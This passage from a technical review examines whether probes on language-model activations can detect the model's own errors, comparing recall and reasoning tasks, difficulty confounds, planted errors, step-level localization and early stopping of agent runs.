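The F4 result would be strong evidence of failed transfer if Llama classified most F4 statements correctly, but not if its accuracy were near chance. A researcher could also test the F3 probe on only the F4 statements that Llama classifies correctly. If the probe still scored near 0.57, failed computation could not explain the score.

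Error detectors need a different control, because a test set must include both right and wrong answers. One option is to give a model the same word problems under two conditions, one where it writes out its reasoning and one where it must answer immediately. Llama 3.1 8B would solve most of the problems in the first condition and few in the second. If a detector trained on trivia still performed near chance in the first condition, the difficulty of answering in one pass would not explain the failure. Because prompts alter activations, the researcher would have to train a separate detector on trivia for each condition.

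Repeated attempts would make the labels more informative. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that a wrong final answer can mean either that the problem is beyond the model or that another attempt would succeed. Sampling many solutions can distinguish these cases. A detector given only the question has the same input on every attempt, so it can't distinguish them. At best, it can predict the share of attempts that will succeed.

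Mehrafarin and Konstas tested more directly what an activation contains. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning, one at a time, into the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer, and recorded whether the model now answered correctly. Llama solved 0.4% of the multistep arithmetic problems without written reasoning, but a linear probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88, which copied activations would produce the right answer. So once a model has written some of the steps, an activation can contain readable information about the solution to a problem the model can't solve in one pass. Some of these activations may work only because the model was about to write the answer.

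Mehrafarin and Konstas's results also suggest that subject still matters when every task involves reasoning. In Llama, probes trained on one type of reasoning and tested on another averaged 0.62 to 0.75 when neither type was arithmetic. Transfer to or from arithmetic averaged only 0.55 to 0.63. The researchers think this may be because the arithmetic tasks need more computation. If so, these results again can't separate the effect of subject from that of the number of steps.

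Vicidomini proposes an experiment that would change how the model reaches an answer while keeping the wording almost constant. The model would read pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", which differ only in the operator. The researcher would check that the model can do the arithmetic before looking for a truth direction.

In 14 models with under 4 billion parameters, Vicidomini had already found truth directions for different kinds of fact, such as people's native languages and products' manufacturers. The angles between these directions were similar from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise. Vicidomini predicts that a direction for arithmetic will fit into this arrangement, but less closely than the factual ones. If it were perpendicular to all of them, the shared arrangement would be specific to stored facts. Vicidomini expects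 models of this size to do little arithmetic beyond single-digit sums, so a version of the test with several operations would need larger models.

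## Whether a detector reads the model's own state or the question's difficulty

A probe can predict a model's errors by recognizing hard questions. Almost any model is more likely to miss a question about a minor poet's father than one about the capital of France, and more likely to miss a competition problem than 5 + 2. If a probe relies on this, another model could make the same prediction from the question alone, and the probe would reveal nothing specific to the model it was trained on. It could also appear to work on both recall and math by detecting rare names in one and long calculations in the other. There would then be little reason to expect a probe trained on one to work on the other.

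Models represent difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that linear probes predicted how hard people find problems from a school math competition, with correlations up to 0.88. On problems from the same competition, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that probes predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. A baseline that used only the words of the problem predicted success less well, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.47. But the probes also beat this baseline at predicting human difficulty, so their advantage in predicting success need not come from information about the model itself.

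### Predictions by outsiders

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well a classifier can predict a model's errors from the question alone. They gave each question to sBERT, a text model with only 22.7 million parameters and very little factual knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. On five sets of short factual questions, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83.

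Some of the cues are simple, such as the type of answer a question calls for. LLaMA correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka dataset but only 40% of those with numerical answers. Other cues come from bad labels. The ParaRel dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a predictor can learn that answers about people's fields are often marked wrong.

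Seo and colleagues then removed some of these cues. They dropped questions with only two possible answers from HotpotQA, and tested on ParaRel subjects that were absent from the training data. The last column shows how much of the distance between sBERT's score and a perfect 1.0 LLaMA's own activations closed:

| Questions | sBERT | LLaMA's own activations | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 35% |
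| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 30% |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 39% |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 40% |

Both predictors got worse without the cues, so the original scores depended heavily on them. Seo and colleagues also conclude that probes rely more on information about the model once the cues are gone, because the difference between the two AUROCs grows. But a high sBERT score leaves the probe less room for improvement, and the probe closes nearly the same share of the distance between the sBERT score and a perfect score with or without the cues.

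LLaMA is also about 350 times larger than sBERT, so its activations may predict its errors better because they represent the questions better, rather than because they contain information about LLaMA itself. A fairer comparison would use a different model of similar size.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made that comparison with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They fine-tuned each model to predict, from the question alone, whether it or the other model would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. However, Llama gets about 78% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. The AUROCs are more informative:

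| | Predicted by Llama | Predicted by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's results | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen's results | 0.732 | 0.763 |

Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Its lead was larger when it predicted its own results, which may reflect a little self-knowledge, but Llama showed no sign of any. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in other pairs of models either. They conclude that predicting correctness is mostly a general skill that one model can apply to another.

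### The premium gap

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide a model's self-knowledge. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of grade-school word problems).

For each model, they trained linear probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own activations at the last token of the question. The others used activations from the other two models, or from a text-embedding model of similar size, as they read the same question. The *premium gap* is the advantage of the model's own activations over the best of the others:

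$$\text{premium gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best other}}$$

On the full test sets, averaged over layers, Gemma had a small gap of 0.017 to 0.021 on factual questions. The gaps for Llama and Qwen were between −0.012 and 0.002, and no model had a positive gap in math. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' factual errors, so its small gap may only mean that its activations are more informative in general.

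Gemma and Llama were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. This agreement could hide a real premium gap, because if Gemma's activations show that Gemma doesn't know an answer, they also predict that Llama will probably get it wrong, even though they contain nothing about Llama.

### Questions on which the models disagree

Suppose that model A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and that model B agrees with A on 80 of them, 40 right and 40 wrong. Three probes try to predict A's results, each giving only a high or a low score. The first reads A's own state but makes a mistake on one question in five. The second reads B's state perfectly. The third reads only difficulty, which predicts A's result on 70 of the 80 questions where the models agree and on half of the other 20. Their AUROCs are:

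| What the probe reads | All 100 questions | 80 agreements | 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own state, imperfectly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B's state, perfectly | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Difficulty | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The three probes can be told apart on the 20 disagreements but not on the full set. Ashuach and colleagues call a set of such disagreements a *disagreement subset*. They trained their probes on all the questions and used the subset only for testing. If they had also used the subset for training, a probe could have learned to reverse B's signal, because on those questions A is right exactly when B is wrong.

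On the disagreement subsets, the premium gaps were:

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

All nine factual gaps were statistically significant, and none of the math results showed a significant advantage. Small neural networks showed the same pattern as linear probes. On factual questions, the gap was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15. In math, no layer showed a consistent advantage.

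Ashuach and colleagues conclude that factual errors depend partly on what each model has memorized, while math errors depend on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model. This distinction would reconcile their results with those of Xiao and colleagues, who did not test disagreements separately.

They also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Probes kept 54% to 75% of their margin over chance on factual questions and 76% on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" suggests a hard topic. On GSM1K, the probes dropped to chance, since a phrase like "savings account" reveals little about the calculation. So even within math, two probes with similar scores can rely on different cues.

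### How much a model's own activations add

Using the model's own activations raises AUROC on factual questions by only 0.015 to 0.034. Ashuach and colleagues describe this advantage as about 5%, which is the gain as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score.

The gap and the share determine the underlying scores, because the best outside AUROC equals 1 − (gap / share). For Gemma on HotpotQA, the gap is 0.025 and the share is 4.8%, so the best outside probe scored about 0.48 and Gemma's own about 0.50. Across the nine factual settings, the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the range to about 0.53 to 0.59.

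A gap can therefore appear even when a model's own probe performs at chance, if the outside probe performs below chance. This can happen when the outside probe detects the other model's state, as in the example with A and B. Such a gap would still be evidence that activations contain model-specific information, but about the other model. The best-layer results are more convincing because each model's own probe was above chance.

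Gemma's own probes scored about 0.75 to 0.79 on all the factual questions. So most of what a question-only probe detects on trivia seems to be available to other models too.

The MATH results are stronger evidence than the GSM1K results. Each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 MATH problems, more than on any of the factual sets, so an AUROC gap of 0.02 should have been detectable. Each pair disagreed on only 142 to 216 GSM1K problems. With 200 problems, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a small gap could easily go unnoticed.

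A model's own probe and the best outside probe can also score about the same when neither predicts the model's errors. For Gemma on MATH, both scored about 0.66 on the disagreements, so the outside probe could predict some of Gemma's errors. For Llama, both scored about 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

### Factual questions with more than one step

Ashuach and colleagues count HotpotQA as recall because they gave the models no supporting articles. But one HotpotQA question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. To answer it, a model normally has to identify the actress and then recall her position.

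The premium gap was 0.015 to 0.025 on HotpotQA and 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA. A model's own activations therefore keep their advantage when a question requires combining facts. Ashuach and colleagues found a divide between facts and math, which differs from the divide between recall and compositional tasks.

This is still weak evidence that probes detect failures of composition, because a detector of weak recall, as Cheang and colleagues describe, would catch errors caused by a missing fact. A better test would use only the HotpotQA questions for which the model knows each separate fact. If the premium gap remained, weak knowledge of those facts would be unlikely to explain it.

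### A larger model

Ashuach and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen-3-32B. They predicted its errors, and also used it as another outside source for the three smaller models to test whether a larger model could predict their factual errors just by understanding the questions better. The smaller models' own activations kept the same advantage on disagreements, although on Mintaka it was statistically significant only for Llama.

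When Qwen-3-32B was the model to predict, its gap was 0.022 on TriviaQA, 0.015 on HotpotQA and zero on Mintaka, and there was no advantage in math. At its best layer, the HotpotQA gap was 0.045, but the TriviaQA gap was only 0.012 and not significant. The replication therefore found the same pattern in one larger model, but less consistently.

With the larger model included, the smaller models' own probes scored 0.09 to 0.17 below the best outside probe on GSM1K. This gap would make sense if a stronger model represents a word problem's difficulty more accurately, but GSM1K is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

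### Signals that may not exist yet

These probes used the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. By then, the model may already have retrieved the answer to a factual question, for which Ashuach and colleagues allowed a response of only 32 tokens. On math problems, it could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and the activations may not yet show that it will drop a minus sign in the sixth line. The lack of a premium gap in math could therefore mean that the signal doesn't exist yet, rather than that math errors are equally detectable from any model's activations.

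Results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, partly support this explanation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, linear probes that read only the question predicted success in math with an AUROC of 0.78 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort. But a baseline that used only the words of the problem also declined, from 0.68 to 0.58. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may have been present in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

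*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a probe's signal depends on the model's computation. The model read about an ant moving around a grid and had to judge a proposed final position. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, a probe on its activations scored 0.58, close to the 0.54 from its output. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59. Within the same task, the activations therefore added much more to the output when the model could follow part of the path.

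Signals can also strengthen as a model reasons. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between a probe's scores for successful and failed solutions grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the steps accumulated. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was largest at the first step. After several steps, however, another model could also read what has been written, so a probe needs to beat a baseline that uses the text.

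### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Lu (2026) did this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Lu sampled eight answers to each math problem or question about film actors, kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and took activations from the last token of the answer, after any written reasoning. The correctness direction is the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. Each question contributes one right and one wrong answer, so anything that difficulty adds equally to both activations cancels out.

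Lu also asked the models whether their answers were correct, then examined cases where they were confident but mistaken. A direction that represents correctness should give higher scores to right answers the model labeled wrong than to wrong answers it labeled right. Lu applied the direction derived from math questions to film questions, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the wrong answers that the model had labeled right scored higher.

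Recall and math therefore seem to share a signal that reflects more than difficulty, but it tracks the model's assessment of its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. A detector that relies on this signal would tend to miss errors that the model rates as correct, as would a probe for the verdicts that Kumaran and colleagues studied. Lu did not test other models' activations, so we don't know whether the signal is specific to the model that wrote the answer. Another model that read the same answer might assess it the same way.

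## Whether detectors trained on reasoning catch its errors

A detector trained on trivia might fail on reasoning because reasoning errors leave no readable signal. Detectors trained on reasoning can test this. Detectors trained on GSM8K word problems predicted success somewhat better than chance, but they used only the question. Once a model has written some of its reasoning, a detector can also use the activations from that text to try to predict whether a partial answer, a single step or the final result is right.

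### Answers reached along the way

Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer, often produce an answer, recheck it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct in six open reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They divided each chain of reasoning at words like "wait" and "alternatively", then used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer from each passage and mark it right or wrong. The probe was a small neural network that used the last layer's activation at the end of the passage. In many cases, a purely linear version worked best.

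They used three math datasets (GSM8K, the harder MATH, and the competition AIME) and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. Most AUROCs were above 0.7. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, although that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes also transferred between most of the datasets:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
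|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on logic problems did as well on AIME as the probe trained on AIME itself, which scored 0.80. Transfer from math to logic scored low, but even the probe trained on KnowLogic reached only 0.67 there, which left little room for a transferred probe to do better. Most of these scores are much higher than the 0.50 to 0.60 that directions trained on trivia reached on GSM8K, but those directions used only the question.

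Mehrafarin and Konstas also found signs that reasoning tasks have something in common. Their probes predicted which activations from written reasoning would let a model answer correctly immediately. In both models, a probe trained on one task beat chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs, though often only slightly. The average score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types.

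Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the probes' scores could serve as probabilities. They used the *expected calibration error*, which sorts $N$ predictions into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$. The paper reports an error below 0.1 on the training task, but its detailed results go up to 0.14. Probes trained on other datasets had errors between 0.25 and 0.31 on AIME answers. One likely reason is that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 77% of its intermediate answers right on MATH but 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH would overestimate how many AIME answers are right. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on KnowLogic had the largest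 error, even though only 44% of the answers there were right.

The probes were still useful for stopping a model that had already found the answer. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right 88.6% of the time when it finished its reasoning. Stopping at the first intermediate answer with a probe score above 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 used 19% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5% at a length where the probe achieved 87.4%.

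Training a model on long reasoning may strengthen the signal that probes detect. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has not had this training, did much worse on MATH than a probe on the reasoning version of the model, even when both probes judged only final answers. But the two models also write different solutions and make different mistakes, which could explain the gap without any change in the signal.

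### A hard problem or a bad solution

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their probes with a predictor based only on how hard each problem was. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested such a predictor on 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to 91,573 problems. It predicted whether each solution was right from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution itself. Papers on probes for reasoning report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95.

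A fairer test compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that AUROC drops sharply on this test across several models and benchmarks. The 24% reduction in tokens may also reflect differences in problem difficulty, since a rule that only stopped sooner on easy problems could beat a fixed stopping point.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, examined this problem in more detail. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that is *looped*, meaning that it runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A linear probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether its eventual answer would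 be right:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Classifier using the words in the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Number of proof steps and length of the question | 0.686 |
| Probe on activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to read the same text | 0.770 |

Only 45 of the 412 answers in this test were wrong, so small differences in score mean little. DeBERTa's score is also sensitive to how responses are marked. When Kirin marked each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe rose to 0.777. Still, the probe's large advantage over token probabilities does not extend to every method that reads the text.

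A second set of 1,164 harder questions was designed to control for difficulty. On this set, token probabilities and simple facts about the question scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Adding the probe to the other predictors raised their score by 0.053 to 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the activations may have added nothing.

The probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs. The visible text can explain this result, since the simple word-based classifier reached 75%, but question difficulty can't. The probe may be detecting how soon the model states its answer. In most pairs, the model stated the wrong answer sooner, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. It scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on another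 version of the model, and neither result was clearly better than chance.

The signal also grows stronger with each loop. In a separate test, a probe tried to pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. Using layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. A probe on a non-looped model could also rank answers, so the signal doesn't depend on looping.

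*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports similarly early predictions in ordinary models. After 64 tokens, AUROC was 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But the test had only 86 questions with three answers each, and for most questions the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so these scores may largely reflect how hard the questions were.

### Errors planted by researchers

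Researchers can control for difficulty by inserting an error into a correct solution. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, made 1,400 solutions to 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In 900 of the solutions, they replaced one step with a wrong one. For example, the value might be off by one, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit. Later steps used the wrong value. They tested five variants of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, running one model both with and without its reasoning mode.

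Linear probes distinguished corrupted from clean solutions with an AUROC above 0.98 in every variant. But the same probes scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at predicting which of the planted errors would make the final answer wrong.

These results are compatible because one test compares clean solutions with corrupted ones, while the other compares corrupted solutions with each other. Suppose a probe gives every clean solution a score of 0.1 and every corrupted one 0.9. It detects corruption perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which corrupted solutions fail is 0.5 because they all have the same score. Whether a planted error causes failure also depends on what the model does next. For instance, the model might ignore the wrong value and recalculate it from the question.

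The near-chance result is still weaker evidence than it appears. Goel and colleagues counted a failure only if the model got the problem wrong after the planted error but right without it. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems in their standard mode, so most corrupted solutions could not count as failures even when the final answer was wrong. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 problems from clean solutions and 25 of the same 30 after planted errors. There are then 5 failures, and the other 95 cases include 70 wrong answers. A detector that perfectly identified wrong final answers would score only

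$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{25 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 70}{95} \approx 0.63$$

The detection result may not hold for errors that models make themselves. A model may assign low probability to a planted error, such as adding two numbers where the problem calls for multiplication. It gave its own errors enough probability to generate them, so its activations may not mark them as unusual. With factual statements, Servedio and colleagues found that probes did much worse on models' own wrong answers than on artificial ones.

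Probes could detect some of the planted errors without any reasoning by the model. Averaging the activations at layer 0, before the model has combined any tokens, gave an AUROC of about 0.91. Probes trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so they had not just memorized each type. However, several types could share surface cues, such as unusually large numbers.

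Acting on the detectors' warnings brought little benefit. In a test of 65 corrupted solutions with Qwen2.5-3B, telling the model to recheck its work changed no outcomes. Regenerating the suspect step fixed 21 answers but spoiled 16 that would have been right. Sampling several continuations and choosing the one with the least error-like activations fixed 4 and spoiled 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same method fixed 4 and spoiled none, using roughly ten times the usual computation.

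Kirin reports similar trouble using a signal to improve reasoning. Withholding the 30% of answers that a probe rated lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points, but no attempt to make the model generate better answers worked.

### Finding the step that goes wrong

A detector that flags a whole solution doesn't show where to correct it. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, looked for the first bad step by tracking how activations change. They averaged the activations over each step's tokens and reduced the result to a short list of numbers, $z_t$ for step $t$. They then measured the size of the latest change and how much it differed from the previous change:

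$$v_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert, \qquad a_t = \lVert z_t - 2z_{t-1} + z_{t-2}\rVert$$

Suppose four steps are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 3). The changes between consecutive steps have lengths 1, 1 and 3. The first two changes are identical, so $a_3$ is 0. The last is longer and at a right angle to them, so $a_4$ is about 3.2. A detector based on these features would flag the fourth step.

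They trained two detectors. The "teacher" uses these features but needs to know which steps of the solution are correct, even at test time, so nobody could use it in practice. The "student" learns to imitate the teacher from activations alone. They tested both on two sets of math solutions (ProcessBench and PRM800K) and two sets of mostly factual text (HaluEval and TruthfulQA), using one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The last two columns give AUROCs when the detectors trained only on the other three datasets:

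| Test set | Linear probe, same dataset | Student, same dataset | Student, other datasets | Teacher, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.592 |
| PRM800K | 0.913 | 0.998 | 0.513 | 0.690 |
| HaluEval | 0.786 | 0.884 | 0.583 | 0.867 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.900 | 0.965 | 0.514 | 0.913 |

The student beat an ordinary linear probe on data like its training data but was close to chance on most new datasets. Adding the other math set to the training data did not prevent this. The student also failed when Alvarez and Baheri applied it to a different language model, which is less surprising because models arrange their activations differently.

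The teacher's better transfer only weakly supports their interpretation that the student fails to learn a general signal. The teacher measures each step's distance from the average of the correct steps in the same solution, and that average includes the correct steps themselves. If all activations were random noise and a solution had $n$ correct steps, the average squared distance would be proportional to $1 - 1/n$ for a correct step and $1 + 1/n$ for a wrong one. With five correct steps, this distance would be 50% larger for wrong steps even though the activations contained no information about errors.

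The labels may also raise the student's score. Alvarez and Baheri labeled every step after the first error as wrong, so later steps are more often labeled wrong, and a detector can do better by estimating how far along a step is. On the stricter task of finding the first error in ProcessBench, the student was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a method based on token probabilities.

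*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) examines how activations change between layers instead of between steps. In medical reasoning, they fluctuated more during factually wrong steps, especially in the middle and late layers, even among steps of similar length. But a factual error in a chain of reasoning may be a failure of recall, so this result doesn't show that the method would catch a false inference from correct facts.

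Subhnil and colleagues define the decisive step by its consequences. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters continue unfinished solutions to hard math problems many times, and recorded how often the continuations succeeded. If $V_t$ is the success rate after step $t$, the best rate still ahead in that solution is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \geq t} V_{t'}$$

The decisive step is the first one at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. For example, if a model makes a sign error and never recovers, the success rate is high before the error and near zero afterward.

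Their main probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only text features, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.77 to 0.78. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe missed 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures that had a decisive step, but only 47% of those where the model could still have recovered. A different threshold would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. A probe trained differently ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so the activations seem to contain information about the difference that the main probe did not use well.

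Finding the decisive step was even harder. The step usually came late, so a simple rule placed it at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 solutions. An average of five probes beat the rule with one training method but not another. Noisy labels may partly explain the failure, because Subhnil and colleagues often estimated success rates from only 4 to 16 continuations.

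### Errors and false alarms over many steps

Even a good step-level detector can produce many false alarms on a long solution. Suppose a model writes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of correct steps. If errors at different steps are independent of each other, and false alarms are too, then

$$P(\text{all ten steps right}) = 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

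$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{all ten steps right}) = 1 - 0.90^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The model gets every step right in about 60% of chains, and the detector raises at least one false alarm on about 65% of those.

Suppose the detector also catches 80% of wrong steps. Out of 1,000 chains, it would flag about 376 of the 401 that contain an error and 390 of the 599 that don't, so more than half of the flagged chains would contain no errors. It could flag only about 1% of correct steps if it were to raise a false alarm on just 10% of correct ten-step chains, and only about 0.1% for chains of a hundred steps. The localization guarantee that Alvarez and Baheri prove for their method weakens in the same way, because it subtracts a false-alarm term that grows with the number of correct steps before the first error.

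Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that later steps can reuse earlier errors. Errors are also likely to cluster in hard problems. If each step is right 95% of the time, between 50% and 95% of ten-step chains could be fully correct. The share is 50% if no chain has more than one error, and 95% if the errors all fall in the same 5% of chains.

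False alarms can cluster too. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let through 98% of the runs that would succeed. Together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. By the same reasoning, a 10% false-alarm rate at each of ten steps could affect from 10% to 100% of correct chains. Some chains probably contain features that set off the detector repeatedly, so the 65% calculated by assuming independence may be too pessimistic. Developers can avoid that assumption by measuring false alarms over whole chains and setting the thresholds accordingly.

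### Agents and larger models

Ruan and colleagues trained probes on *agents*, models that carry out a task through repeated actions, and used the probes to end runs that seemed likely to fail. The agents were three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, working in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. The researchers set the thresholds for up to six rounds together, so that 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could continue. Ending runs early reduced generated tokens by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and task. The probes were already informative in the first round, when predictors that used only visible behavior were barely better than chance.

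Ruan and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 299 successful test runs to certify with 95% confidence that the detector would let at least 99% of successful runs continue. The developer needs more if the detector stops any of those test runs.

But agents may also fail mainly on hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that just gives each run its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty runs, but 0.50 within each task. In the agent datasets the paper analyzes, fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons behind an ordinary AUROC were between runs of the same task by the same model.

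One study trained linear probes on two open coding agents, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that had each tried 500 tasks ten times. Among runs of the same task, early predictors of failure, including these probes, had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55. In simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when this AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions improved later in a run for some weaker agents. With three Llama 3 models, the AUROC of a predictor based on visible behavior rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

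The savings that Ruan and colleagues report could therefore come partly from abandoning hard tasks. Abandoning them may be worthwhile, but it doesn't require detecting that a particular run has gone wrong. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that probes could predict the outcome of a coding agent's edits up to 25 steps ahead. Here too, it would help to know how well the predictions separate good runs from bad runs of the same task.

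There is little evidence from larger current models. The largest reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues probed has 70 billion parameters and dates from early 2025. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, but they used only its visible behavior, which predicted failure within tasks no better than chance. There appear to be no comparable tests of activations in larger current reasoning models.

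Nearly all of these detectors also trained on reasoning, so their results can't show whether training on recall would have been enough. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) comes closest to testing this. Its probes target false names and other entities in long answers, and its evaluations include mathematical reasoning on MATH. Success on MATH would be more direct evidence of transfer than the experiments with trivia and unwritten calculations, but the probes could still succeed by recognizing hard problems. No known test applies a recall-trained probe to individual written steps and checks whether it finds the wrong one.
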